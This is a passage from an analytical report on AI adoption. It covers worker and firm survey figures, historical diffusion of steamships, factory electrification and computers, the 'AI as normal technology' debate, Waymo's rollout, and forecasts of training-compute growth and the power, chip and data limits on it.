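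The two methods show nearly the same growth. Microsoft's US figure rose from 26.3% in the first half of 2025 to 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Stanford HAI and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is a 25% increase, compared with 24% in the survey over the same period. Since the survey relies on what people say and Microsoft's figure on what their computers record, this is good evidence that use is growing by about a fifth a year, even though the level is uncertain.

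### How much people use it

The 53% includes both people who use AI all day and people who use it once a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that only about a quarter of users use generative AI every day. Since 62% of working-age Americans use it at all, about 15% of that group use it daily.

Daily use at work is rarer. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, gives these shares of workers for November 2025:

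- 40.7% used generative AI for their job at all
- 35.2% had used it in the previous week
- 12.0% had used it every day of that week

Allen also cites a Gallup poll from mid-2025 that put daily use at 8%.

Bick and colleagues estimate the share of working hours that involve AI by asking people on how many days they used it and for how long each day. Because people answer in broad bands, such as 15 to 59 minutes, the published version of the paper gives a range of 1% to 7% of all US work hours in late 2024. To estimate time savings, they ask users how many more hours the same work would have taken without AI. Users can only guess, since they did not do the work both ways.

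The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* shows how the central estimates have changed over time. The last two columns below show these estimates divided by the share of workers who used AI that week, which roughly indicates how much AI matters to each user.

| | Workers who used AI in the past week | Work hours assisted by AI | Work hours saved | Hours assisted, per user | Hours saved, per user |
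|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 28.2% | 4.1% | 1.6% | 14.5% | 5.7% |
| Q2 2026 | 39.2% | 6.3% | 2.2% | 16.1% | 5.6% |

The FRED Blog concludes that workers are using AI tools more and saving more time. This holds for the workforce as a whole, which now saves about 53 minutes per worker in a 40-hour week, but nearly all of the increase came from new users. The average user relied on AI for slightly more of the week than before but saved no more time, even though the models had improved greatly. New users may get less from AI than the enthusiasts who started early, which would hide gains among experienced users.

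In their study of work tasks, Bick and colleagues call current adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 20% of workers use generative AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% use it in only one out of six. No task has an adoption rate above 70%. So even among people who do nearly the same work, many use AI and many do not. Bick and colleagues also find that people with more experience of AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that use could deepen even if the number of users stopped growing.

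### Why surveys of firms disagree

In a 2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 88% of respondents said their organisation uses AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or IT, up from 78% the year before. This is the highest published adoption figure. The US Census Bureau's figure for the end of 2025 was 18%. The table lists both figures with four other estimates for the United States.

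| Survey | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 2025 | Respondents worldwide whose organisation uses AI | 88% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | November 2025 | US workers whose employer uses AI, according to executives | 78% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | US workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | US workers whose employer uses AI, according to the business | 32% |
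| Census Bureau | December 2025 | US businesses that use AI | 18% |
| Census Bureau, old question | September 2025 | US businesses that use AI to produce goods or services | about 10% |

The last two rows show the effect of wording. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used ChatGPT only to write advertisements could truthfully answer no. In November the bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the rate nearly doubled. Allen finds that the new question raised the rate by 159% in manufacturing, compared with 47% in professional services such as law and consulting, where writing and analysis are the product. If the old and new series are joined, most of the apparent increase comes from the change in wording.

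The second cause is weighting. Businesses with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers. Suppose 17% of these businesses use AI and 37% of larger ones do. The share of firms using AI is

0.95 × 17 + 0.05 × 37 ≈ 18%

but the share of workers whose employer uses AI is

0.27 × 17 + 0.73 × 37 ≈ 32%

These match the two Census figures that *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports for the winter of 2025–26. Both are correct, but the first describes the typical business and the second describes the typical worker's employer.

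Allen considers sampling and weighting the most important reason the surveys differ, but weighting the Census data by employment closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap between 18% and 78%. The rest must come from other differences, such as who answers. Senior executives answer the Survey of Business Uncertainty, and Allen suggests they may know more about their company's AI use but also feel pressure to report it. In the Census survey, about one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the business uses AI. Census respondents may also still take the question to be about substantial use.

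The table also shows that more workers use AI for their job (41%) than work for businesses that tell the Census Bureau they use it (32%). Unless the online panel is badly unrepresentative, many people must be using AI at companies that say they don't use it. This is probably because, as Bick and colleagues suggest, employees can start using a free tool without waiting for their company to adopt it.

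McKinsey's 88% is the least suitable figure for describing ordinary businesses. It is a share of respondents rather than firms, and the survey's smallest size category covers every organisation with less than $100 million in annual revenue. In the United States, 57% of firms have fewer than five employees. Stanford HAI advises readers to treat the McKinsey results as "directional rather than comprehensive". Stanford HAI also gives two figures for the share of organisations that use generative AI, 70% in its highlights and 79% in the text and chart.

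An organisation that uses AI in one function may also use it very little. For nearly every function, fewer than 10% of respondents in the same McKinsey survey said their organisation had scaled up AI agents. The highest rate was 24%, for software engineering at technology companies. These answers are from 2025, before the much more capable agents of 2026, so the current shares are probably higher. Bonney and colleagues similarly find that 57% of US businesses with AI use it in three functions or fewer.

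AI use among firms has grown slowly since the Census Bureau changed its survey question. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. Businesses had expected the rate to reach 22% within six months, but in 2025 adoption had kept up with their forecasts. Executives in the seven countries that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab covers expect only modest growth over the next three years, with a net 4% of firms expecting to start using AI.

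### Differences between countries

Microsoft's figures are the only ones here that cover most of the world. The next table combines data from Stanford HAI, Microsoft, IT之家 and a September 2026 report by the Thai news agency InfoQuest.

| Share of working-age people who use AI | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
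| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | – | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

(IT之家 gives 70.1% for the Emirates in the second quarter, but this was the figure for the first.)

Rankings can give a misleading picture of these changes. The share of Americans using AI rose 1.7 points, more than the world average did, but the country's rank stayed at 21st in the second quarter. The headline of MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) fits the rank but not the rise in share. South Korea and the United States were almost level in early 2025, and a year later South Korea was more than seven points ahead.

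It is uncertain whether the United States trails other rich countries in AI use. In Microsoft's data for late 2025, it was behind Britain, Australia, Canada and Germany. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's survey of executives, which covers those four countries as well as Mexico and South Africa, American firms reported the highest adoption. Adoption by people and by firms can differ, but a complete reversal suggests that at least one method has a bias that varies by country. For example, Windows users may be less typical of the population in the United States than elsewhere, because many Americans own Apple computers.

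In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) use surveys of workers and firms to compare AI adoption in Europe and the United States. They attribute an important part of the differences to the mix of workers and firms in each country. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage employees to use AI.

AI use can also depend on a single product. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Misra and colleagues estimate that AI use there rose from 8% to 20% after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free assistant in January 2025, while American use stayed at about 25%. Microsoft has limited data on China, so the exact numbers are doubtful, but a jump that large is unlikely to be an error.

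Across all countries, AI use closely follows income. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI use and GDP per person, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They argue that the main barrier in poor countries is internet access, not lack of interest. Across the 111 countries with their own estimates, 17% of working-age people use AI, compared with only 9% in the 15 of those countries with the lowest internet access. Among people who are online, the share in those 15 countries is 23%, slightly above the 20% elsewhere.

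This argument is plausible, but the data behind it are weak. In poor countries, people who own a Windows computer are probably richer and better educated than those who go online only by phone, yet Microsoft uses the first group to estimate the behaviour of the second. The formula also treats every country as if at least 10% of people had a computer, to avoid unrealistically low results. For the poorest countries, Misra and colleagues use regional averages, which can produce implausible figures. Burundi has the same estimated AI use as Ethiopia and Eritrea, 6.37%. Because few people in Burundi are online, this implies that 55% of its internet users use AI, which would put the country ahead of France.

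## Histories of how earlier technologies spread and raised productivity

Earlier technologies also reached rich countries long before poor ones. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn measured adoption delays for 15 technologies, from steamships to the internet, in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. The delays had been shrinking for two centuries, so AI spreading faster than the internet did would fit the existing trend.

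### How long technologies took to arrive

An adoption lag is the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Few countries recorded what share of people or firms used a new technology, but many recorded amounts, such as the tonnage of their steamships or the number of cars. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, work out the arrival date from the shape of these records. In simplified form, their equation is

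ln(amount in use) = a + b × t + c × ln(t − T) + an adjustment for income

where t is the year and T is the year the technology arrived. The slope of ln(t − T) is 1/(t − T), so it is five times as steep ten years after arrival as it is fifty years after. If use is still rising steeply in one country and has flattened in another, the technology probably reached the first country later. Each country has its own value of a, which reflects how heavily it uses the technology, so light use alone doesn't make a country look like a late adopter.

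For steam and motor ships, this method gives arrival dates of 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. The lags from the first US steamboat patent in 1788 are 25, 80, 113 and 171 years. These dates come from fitting a whole curve and don't show when the first steamship entered a port.

The average adoption lag was 47 years in the 2008 draft and 45 in the version that Comin and Hobijn (2010) published. Individual lags varied widely, and the median in the draft was 35 years. For nearly a third of the 1,278 country-technology pairs with enough data, the method gave the impossible result that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before its invention, and Comin and Hobijn left these pairs out.

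Newer technologies reached countries sooner after they were invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. The average lag fell by 4.3 years with each later decade of invention. The rate of decline was almost the same before and after 1950, so the speed-up began long before digital technology.

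If AI spreads faster than the internet, it may be continuing an old trend toward shorter adoption lags. Comin and Hobijn date the internet to 1983, 39 years before ChatGPT. If lags shrink by 4.3 years per decade, the lag for a technology invented in 2022 should be about 17 years shorter than the internet's. The internet's lag was already under 15 years in half the countries, so AI's lag there would have to be negative, which is impossible. Comin and Hobijn accept that the trend can't continue forever, and it already can't hold at the same rate for AI. The trend is a reason to expect AI to spread faster than the internet, but it can't be used to estimate how much faster, so a faster start is weak evidence that AI is a break with the past.

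The trend toward shorter lags may be somewhat exaggerated, because the data end in 2003 and each country needs more than ten yearly observations. The measured lag for a technology invented in 1983 therefore can't be much more than ten years, however slowly it reached the poorest countries. This limit matters much less for nineteenth-century inventions, whose lags were already shrinking, so it's unlikely to explain the whole trend.

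*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, extends the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries, including recent digital and renewable-energy technologies. In their estimates, the average lag fell from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. The recent figure again excludes long lags, since nothing invented after 2000 can yet have a lag of 50 years. Generative AI is too new for this method, which needs about a decade of data.

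A technology can reach a country early without being heavily used there. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2013) found that poor countries' lags in adopting technologies had moved closer to those of rich countries over two centuries, but the gap in how widely they used them had grown. Fink and colleagues estimated that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones, and found signs that the gap is closing for technologies that date from after 2000.

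The share of people who use a technology usually follows an S-curve, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the amount of use does not. The amount of AI use could therefore keep growing long after the number of users levels off.

### Electric motors in American factories

Economists who expect AI to raise productivity slowly usually cite the electrification of American factories, a case that the economic historian Paul David made famous. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories worked before electrification. A single steam engine or water wheel turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling on every floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines, which had to stand in rows beneath them. The system turned all day, even if workers needed only a few machines, and a broken shaft could stop an entire room.

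Manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it. At first they replaced only the steam engine. In 1895 a visitor to a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, found one electric motor driving 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Electricity made it easier to bring in power from a distant dam, but the work inside the mill stayed the same.

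The next step was "group drive", in which each motor turned a short shaft for a group of machines. The largest gains came with "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Engineers could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of along a shaft, and change one department without stopping the others. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

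The table combines Devine's output figures with estimates of the share of factory machinery's power that came from electric motors. The 1899 share is David's estimate for about 1900, quoted in Pethokoukis (2023), *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*. The last two shares come from David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*. Output is indexed to 1879 = 100.

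| Year | Share of power from electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | about 0.3% | 127 | 78 |
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 322 | 75 |

For forty years, the spread of electric motors was a poor indicator of their effect on productivity. From 1899 to 1919, they went from a minor source of power to the main one, but output per hour grew only 1.2% a year, down from 1.9% in the previous twenty years. In the 1920s, it grew 5.6% a year, and output per unit of capital, which had fallen for decades, rose by half.

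David and Wright explain the delay mainly by the cost of replacing shaft-driven factories that still worked. Electricity was also expensive until about 1914 to 1917, when large regional power companies began to cut their prices in real terms. In the 1920s, cheap power coincided with an investment boom, and firms built new plants around unit drive.

Electrification was one of several causes of the productivity surge. Mass immigration from Europe ended with the First World War and the laws that followed, and industrial wages rose 50–70% relative to prices within a decade. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Ford's assembly line methods also spread in these years. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, which suggests a common cause, but David and Wright argue that the surge required both the new factories and the new labour market.

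By the end of the 1930s, British factories were about as electrified as American ones, but their productivity growth had sped up much less. Total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined, grew 0.6% a year in British manufacturing before 1914 and 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937. In American manufacturing, its growth rose from 0.7% a year to 5.3% a year in the 1920s. Britain also lost export markets in the 1920s and had fewer secondary-school graduates for the new factories to hire.

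### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This became known as Solow's paradox. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared computers with electrification and suggested that the gains weren't visible because businesses had bought computers but hadn't yet reorganised around them.

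Computers were also less common than they seemed. David and Wright cite estimates that computing equipment provided at most 1.5% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 18.4% in 1992. When Solow made his remark, computers were about as important to the economy as electric motors had been to factories at the start of the 20th century. Pethokoukis notes that productivity growth picked up in the 1990s, after the internet had given businesses new uses for their computers.

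David and Wright warn against using this parallel to make forecasts. The history of electrification shows that a surge can follow a slow start, but it doesn't establish that one will, because many technologies with disappointing early results continue to disappoint.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson have since proposed that part of the delay is a measurement error, which they call the productivity J-curve. When a firm adopts a major technology, its employees spend time redesigning their work, training and trying things that fail. This time is an investment, because it will raise output later, but national accounts mostly don't count it.

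Suppose a firm produces 100 units of output from 100 units of labour and capital, then moves 5% of its staff time to reorganisation. Measured output falls to 95, so productivity appears to drop 5%, although the employees are working just as productively and building something of value. A few years later, the new methods raise output to 108. Measured productivity is now 8% above its starting point, but this overstates the improvement because some of the extra output is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs past its old level, roughly in a J shape.

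The J-curve makes early productivity figures hard to interpret. A small measured gain could mean that the technology isn't very useful, or that firms are investing heavily in reorganisation that the figures don't capture. To tell which, researchers need separate evidence of that investment, such as how much time employees spend on it. Spending on data centres doesn't distort the figures in this way, because statisticians already count buildings and equipment as investment.

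### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also call electricity and the internet "normal", so the word doesn't mean minor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as those technologies did, because it must pass through several stages that proceed at different speeds.

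Invention produces new methods, innovation turns them into products, and diffusion occurs as people and firms adopt the products and change how they work. In Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, the language model is an invention, a code editor with built-in AI is an innovation, and diffusion begins when individuals use it to make simple apps. A language model can improve greatly in a year, but a company may need much longer to change its procedures, contracts and staff training.

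Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, because AI's benefits and harms come mainly from its use. If they are right, growth in training compute or test scores is a poor guide to how soon AI will change the economy.

Part of the delay comes from unwritten knowledge within organisations. An AI system can't learn from a manual how a particular office actually handles exceptions, so developers and users must find out by trial and error, often separately in each organisation. Firms also hesitate to share private data with AI companies, which limits how much one firm's experience can help another.

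Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor also described a tool from the health software company Epic that was meant to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor suspected sepsis.

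Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on ordinary work has held up less well. They cite an early estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5–3.5% of US work hours in 2024, but the published version of that research gives figures twice as high. They also suggest that AI might have spread more slowly than the personal computer if measured by hours of use. They may be right, but the 1984 survey asked workers whether they used a computer, not for how long, so it can't be used to test this.

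### Waymo and the limits set by safety

Driverless cars show how slowly a capable AI system can spread. They improve through a loop in which better software allows more driving, and more driving provides the data for better software. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, used a similar loop to learn chess, playing against itself until it surpassed every human player within hours. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the process has taken more than two decades for driverless cars, because each round puts people at risk and companies can expand only a little at a time.

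Driverless car companies that expanded carelessly did badly. Cruise, owned by General Motors, lost its licence and shut down, and Uber sold its driverless unit. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, expanded more cautiously and now leads. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that its better safety record contributed to its success, though four or five companies are too few to prove it.

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). The company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways that month after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was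 hurt, and then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year.

A far better average record than that of human drivers was therefore not enough to keep the cars on the freeway. Regulators also care about strange mistakes that a human driver would rarely make, partly because every car with the same software might repeat them. They will probably judge AI in hospitals or aircraft the same way.

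Waymo's history is good evidence for slow adoption where errors can kill, but weak evidence of how quickly AI will spread through most office work, such as advertising or programming. A mistake in a marketing draft does little harm, no regulator has to approve the tool, and a colleague can correct the text before anyone else sees it.

### Whether AI can speed up its own adoption

The response *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts much of this account, including that test scores can mislead and that organisations change slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to understate AI's impact. A more specific objection is that AI may be able to help with its own adoption, whereas electricity couldn't help anyone redesign a factory.

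Turning a model into a product is mostly programming, which is what AI does best. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation app. Their counterexample is the systems that recommend posts on social media, which still need up to about a million lines of hand-written code around the AI model. This was a good example when they wrote it, but AI agents can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person about a week, so writing the code is becoming a much smaller obstacle.

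Knowing what software to write is harder than writing it. An AI agent that can program a hospital's scheduling system in a day still has to learn how the nurses swap shifts in practice, and the hospital still has to test the system and persuade people to use it. AI can probably shorten the innovation stage a great deal, but it would shorten the whole process only to the extent that programming caused the delay.

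Firms may also need to reorganise less to use software agents than they did to use motors. An agent can use the same programs, files and email as an employee, so a firm could give it work without changing anything else.

The Taftville mill is a reason for caution, because replacing its steam engine with a motor was also easy but changed little while the mill kept its old layout. The comparison isn't exact, since the motor replaced a source of power and left the weavers' jobs as they were. An agent that could reliably do an entire job would save most of that job's wages immediately, even in a badly organised firm.

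This objection depends on how reliable agents become. So far they fall short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its own employees. If agents reach that standard, the history of electrification will be a much weaker guide to AI. Until then, firms must decide which tasks to hand over to agents and how to check the results, the kind of slow reorganisation Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### AI in the productivity figures

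The OECD expected generative AI to take time to raise productivity, and the time savings that workers report are still modest. If US workers put all the time they say they save into other work, output per hour would be about 2.2% higher than without AI, or roughly 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release.

This figure is probably near the upper end of what the time savings could have added, because some people rest in the time they save or use it to correct the AI's mistakes. It leaves out any improvement in the quality of the work. The savings grew from almost nothing to 1.6% in less than two years, then rose only another 0.6 points in about the same time. This slowdown fits Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better models don't quickly become more useful to the economy, but the large improvement in agents during 2026 came too late to affect these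 figures much.

In *Mind the Gap*, Bick and colleagues find that industries with higher AI adoption have had faster productivity growth in recent years. The relationship is statistically significant and about as strong in Europe as in the United States. They find no clear link between an industry's AI adoption and changes in its employment.

Bick and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the faster growth. Industries that adopt AI early, such as software, may have been improving faster anyway. Similar results in Europe and the United States make a purely American explanation less likely, but they don't rule this one out, because the same industries may lead on both continents.

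If even part of the link is causal, AI's productivity gains have come early by historical standards. They are so far much smaller than the 4.6-point speed-up in American manufacturing in the 1920s, but that speed-up came roughly forty years after the first electric motors entered factories. In 1889, six years after the first motors were introduced, motors supplied about 0.3% of the power for factory machinery, too little to have had a measurable effect on national productivity.

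## Forecasts of how long the growth can last

How much AI eventually adds to productivity depends partly on how long its models keep improving, and so far improving them has required rapidly growing amounts of compute. People have been forecasting when the growth in compute will end since 2018, so we can check the earliest forecasts against what happened.

### What became of the 2018 trend

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute", estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the boom. OpenAI wrote that past trends can't show how long a trend will last, but thought this one could continue for several more years if companies had enough reason to pay for it. Greg Brockman of OpenAI was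 more confident, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives, "We expect this to continue for the next 5 years" (quoted in Carey, 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends*).

Training compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows 11.5× a year. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculate that the trend line had reached 20,000 petaflop/s-days, or 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, when OpenAI released GPT-3. The table extends their line and compares it with the estimates for the largest models.

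| Model | Date | On the 2018 trend (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Trend ÷ estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 69 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4.3 × 10²⁹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 870 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 7.6 × 10³⁰ | just under 10²⁷ | about 7,600 |

Brockman's five years ended in mid-2023, when the largest known model had used far less compute than the trend predicted. The trend had broken almost as soon as OpenAI published it. A 2021 forum post, *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counted less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. This pause depends on OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero, which is much higher than the one in Epoch AI's newer list. The rapid growth before the pause doesn't depend on that estimate, since by OpenAI's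 figures Google's 2016 translation system used about 13,600 times as much compute as AlexNet, a doubling every three and a half months.

The sceptics argued that rising costs would limit the growth. Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, it would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. Lohn and Musser calculated that a model on the trend line would cost more than the entire US GDP by June 2026. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, this would be delayed only until May 2027.

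Lohn and Musser were right that the growth rate had to fall, but knowing that a rate can't last is little help in predicting how fast growth will be afterwards. The doubling time lengthened from 3.4 months to a little over five, and growth remained very fast. They also expected AI progress to depend less on compute and more on better algorithms and specialised applications, but developers went on to train Grok 4 with about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute.

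### Four limits on a training run in 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI started from physical supplies instead. It considered four possible limits on a training run in 2030: electrical power, chips, data, and delays in communication between chips. For the first three, it estimated how much would exist, how much one developer could use and how large a run that would support. It ran the calculation many times, drawing a value for each uncertain number from a range.

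| Limit | What one developer could use | Largest training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delays | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

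Taking the limits together, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, in line with growth of 4× a year. Power would probably run short first, followed by chips.

The power estimate compares demand with supply. Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,000 H100s, which needed about 27 megawatts including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times as large. Epoch expected chips to become 4 times as energy-efficient, a switch to 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last 3 times as long. The power needed would therefore rise by a factor of

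5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 200

to about 6 GW. On the supply side, Epoch expected US data centres to have 90 GW of capacity by 2030, with 60 GW going to ordinary computing and 30 GW to AI. If the leading company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for one run, it would have about 8 GW, slightly more than it needed.

This supply forecast now looks low. The world's AI data centres had nearly 30 GW of capacity by the end of 2025. If half was in the United States, the share Epoch AI assumes in its study of power demand, the country was already halfway to the 2030 figure. Time is a bigger obstacle to further growth than money. Epoch AI estimates that even building new power plants for a training run would cost only about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But a new transmission line typically takes ten years, and new power plants in the US have recently waited an average of five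 years for a grid connection.

Chip supply has also grown quickly. Epoch calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company could get a fifth of the world's supply, the total would have to be about 100 million. The world had about 20 million at the end of 2025, and with sales growing 2.5× a year, it would pass 100 million during 2027. The bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into a finished chip.

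Data is the most uncertain limit. Epoch estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, some 30 times the largest known training set. Under the Chinchilla analysis, parameters and data should grow in proportion, so 30 times the data would call for 30 times the parameters and 900 times the compute, enough for a run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Images and video might add another 400 trillion tokens, but nobody knows how much they would improve a model's reasoning. Developers can also have models generate training data and keep only answers that pass a check, such as code that works. Epoch estimated that this might roughly double the compute needed for a given model.

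Communication delays can limit the size of a training run because the chips must combine their results and update the model after each batch of data before starting the next. Suppose data centres across the United States train one model together and need 0.11 seconds to exchange results after each batch. In 300 days they can make at most 240 million updates. With 60 million tokens in a batch, the model trains on about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ tokens, enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Larger batches would raise the limit, but beyond a certain size they add little to what the model learns. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that data movement starts to limit training at a much smaller scale, above 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is a tenth of the size that Epoch considers feasible in its 2030 study.

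The 2024 forecast has held up so far if growth is counted from when Epoch published it. The largest training run at that time had used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and two years of growth at 4× a year gives 8 × 10²⁶, close to the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. But Google had released the model from that run eight months earlier, in December 2023. If growth is counted from then, the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is less than half the predicted level. The largest run would have to grow about 3.5× a year from now on to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030.

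Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a later report that Google DeepMind commissioned, reaches a similar conclusion. It expects training the largest models of 2030 to take about 10²⁹ FLOP and about 10 GW of power, on hardware costing hundreds of billions of dollars. It finds no technical limit that would clearly stop growth before then and considers investment the main uncertainty.

### Longer runs and longer waits

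The limit of about nine months on a training run comes from the reasoning in Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run*, where a researcher with a deadline can start early or wait for better hardware. Suppose hardware and algorithms together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, and the researcher can't upgrade either during the run. The benefit of a run lasting T years is then proportional to

T × e^(−g × T)

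which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI uses growth rates of 3× a year for algorithms and 1.35× for hardware, so g is ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4 and the best length is about 8.6 months.

If run length kept growing at its recent rate of 1.4× a year, the longest runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing replaced the lost growth, training compute would then grow about 3.6× a year (5 ÷ 1.4) instead of 5×. The slowdown may already have begun, because Epoch AI cites reports that frontier runs have settled at about two months. Developers can make up the difference only by using more or faster chips.

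More chips require larger projects, which take longer to complete. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company must wait at each level of investment.

| What the company must do | Investment | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
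| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Have a chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a project takes. Investors are unlikely to fund a thousandfold expansion all at once, so they wait to see what one generation of models earns before funding the next, and longer projects lengthen that wait. Epoch calculated that OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030 if its growth continued at the same rate, but around 2035 with these delays.

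The size of the effect is uncertain. Epoch accepts that the added wait could be much shorter, and xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. There is also no sign yet of the delay in OpenAI's compute. The calculation assumed that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2× a year, but the company planned to roughly triple its spending on compute in 2026. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because companies arranged much of the capacity arriving in 2026 when projects were smaller.

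### When one run would need all the chips

Training compute has grown faster than chip sales, which can't continue indefinitely. If the largest run grows 5× a year and the supply of computing power grows 2.5×, the run's share of the supply doubles every year. The time until it reaches a given limit is

years = ln(limit ÷ starting share) ÷ ln(growth of the run ÷ growth of the supply)

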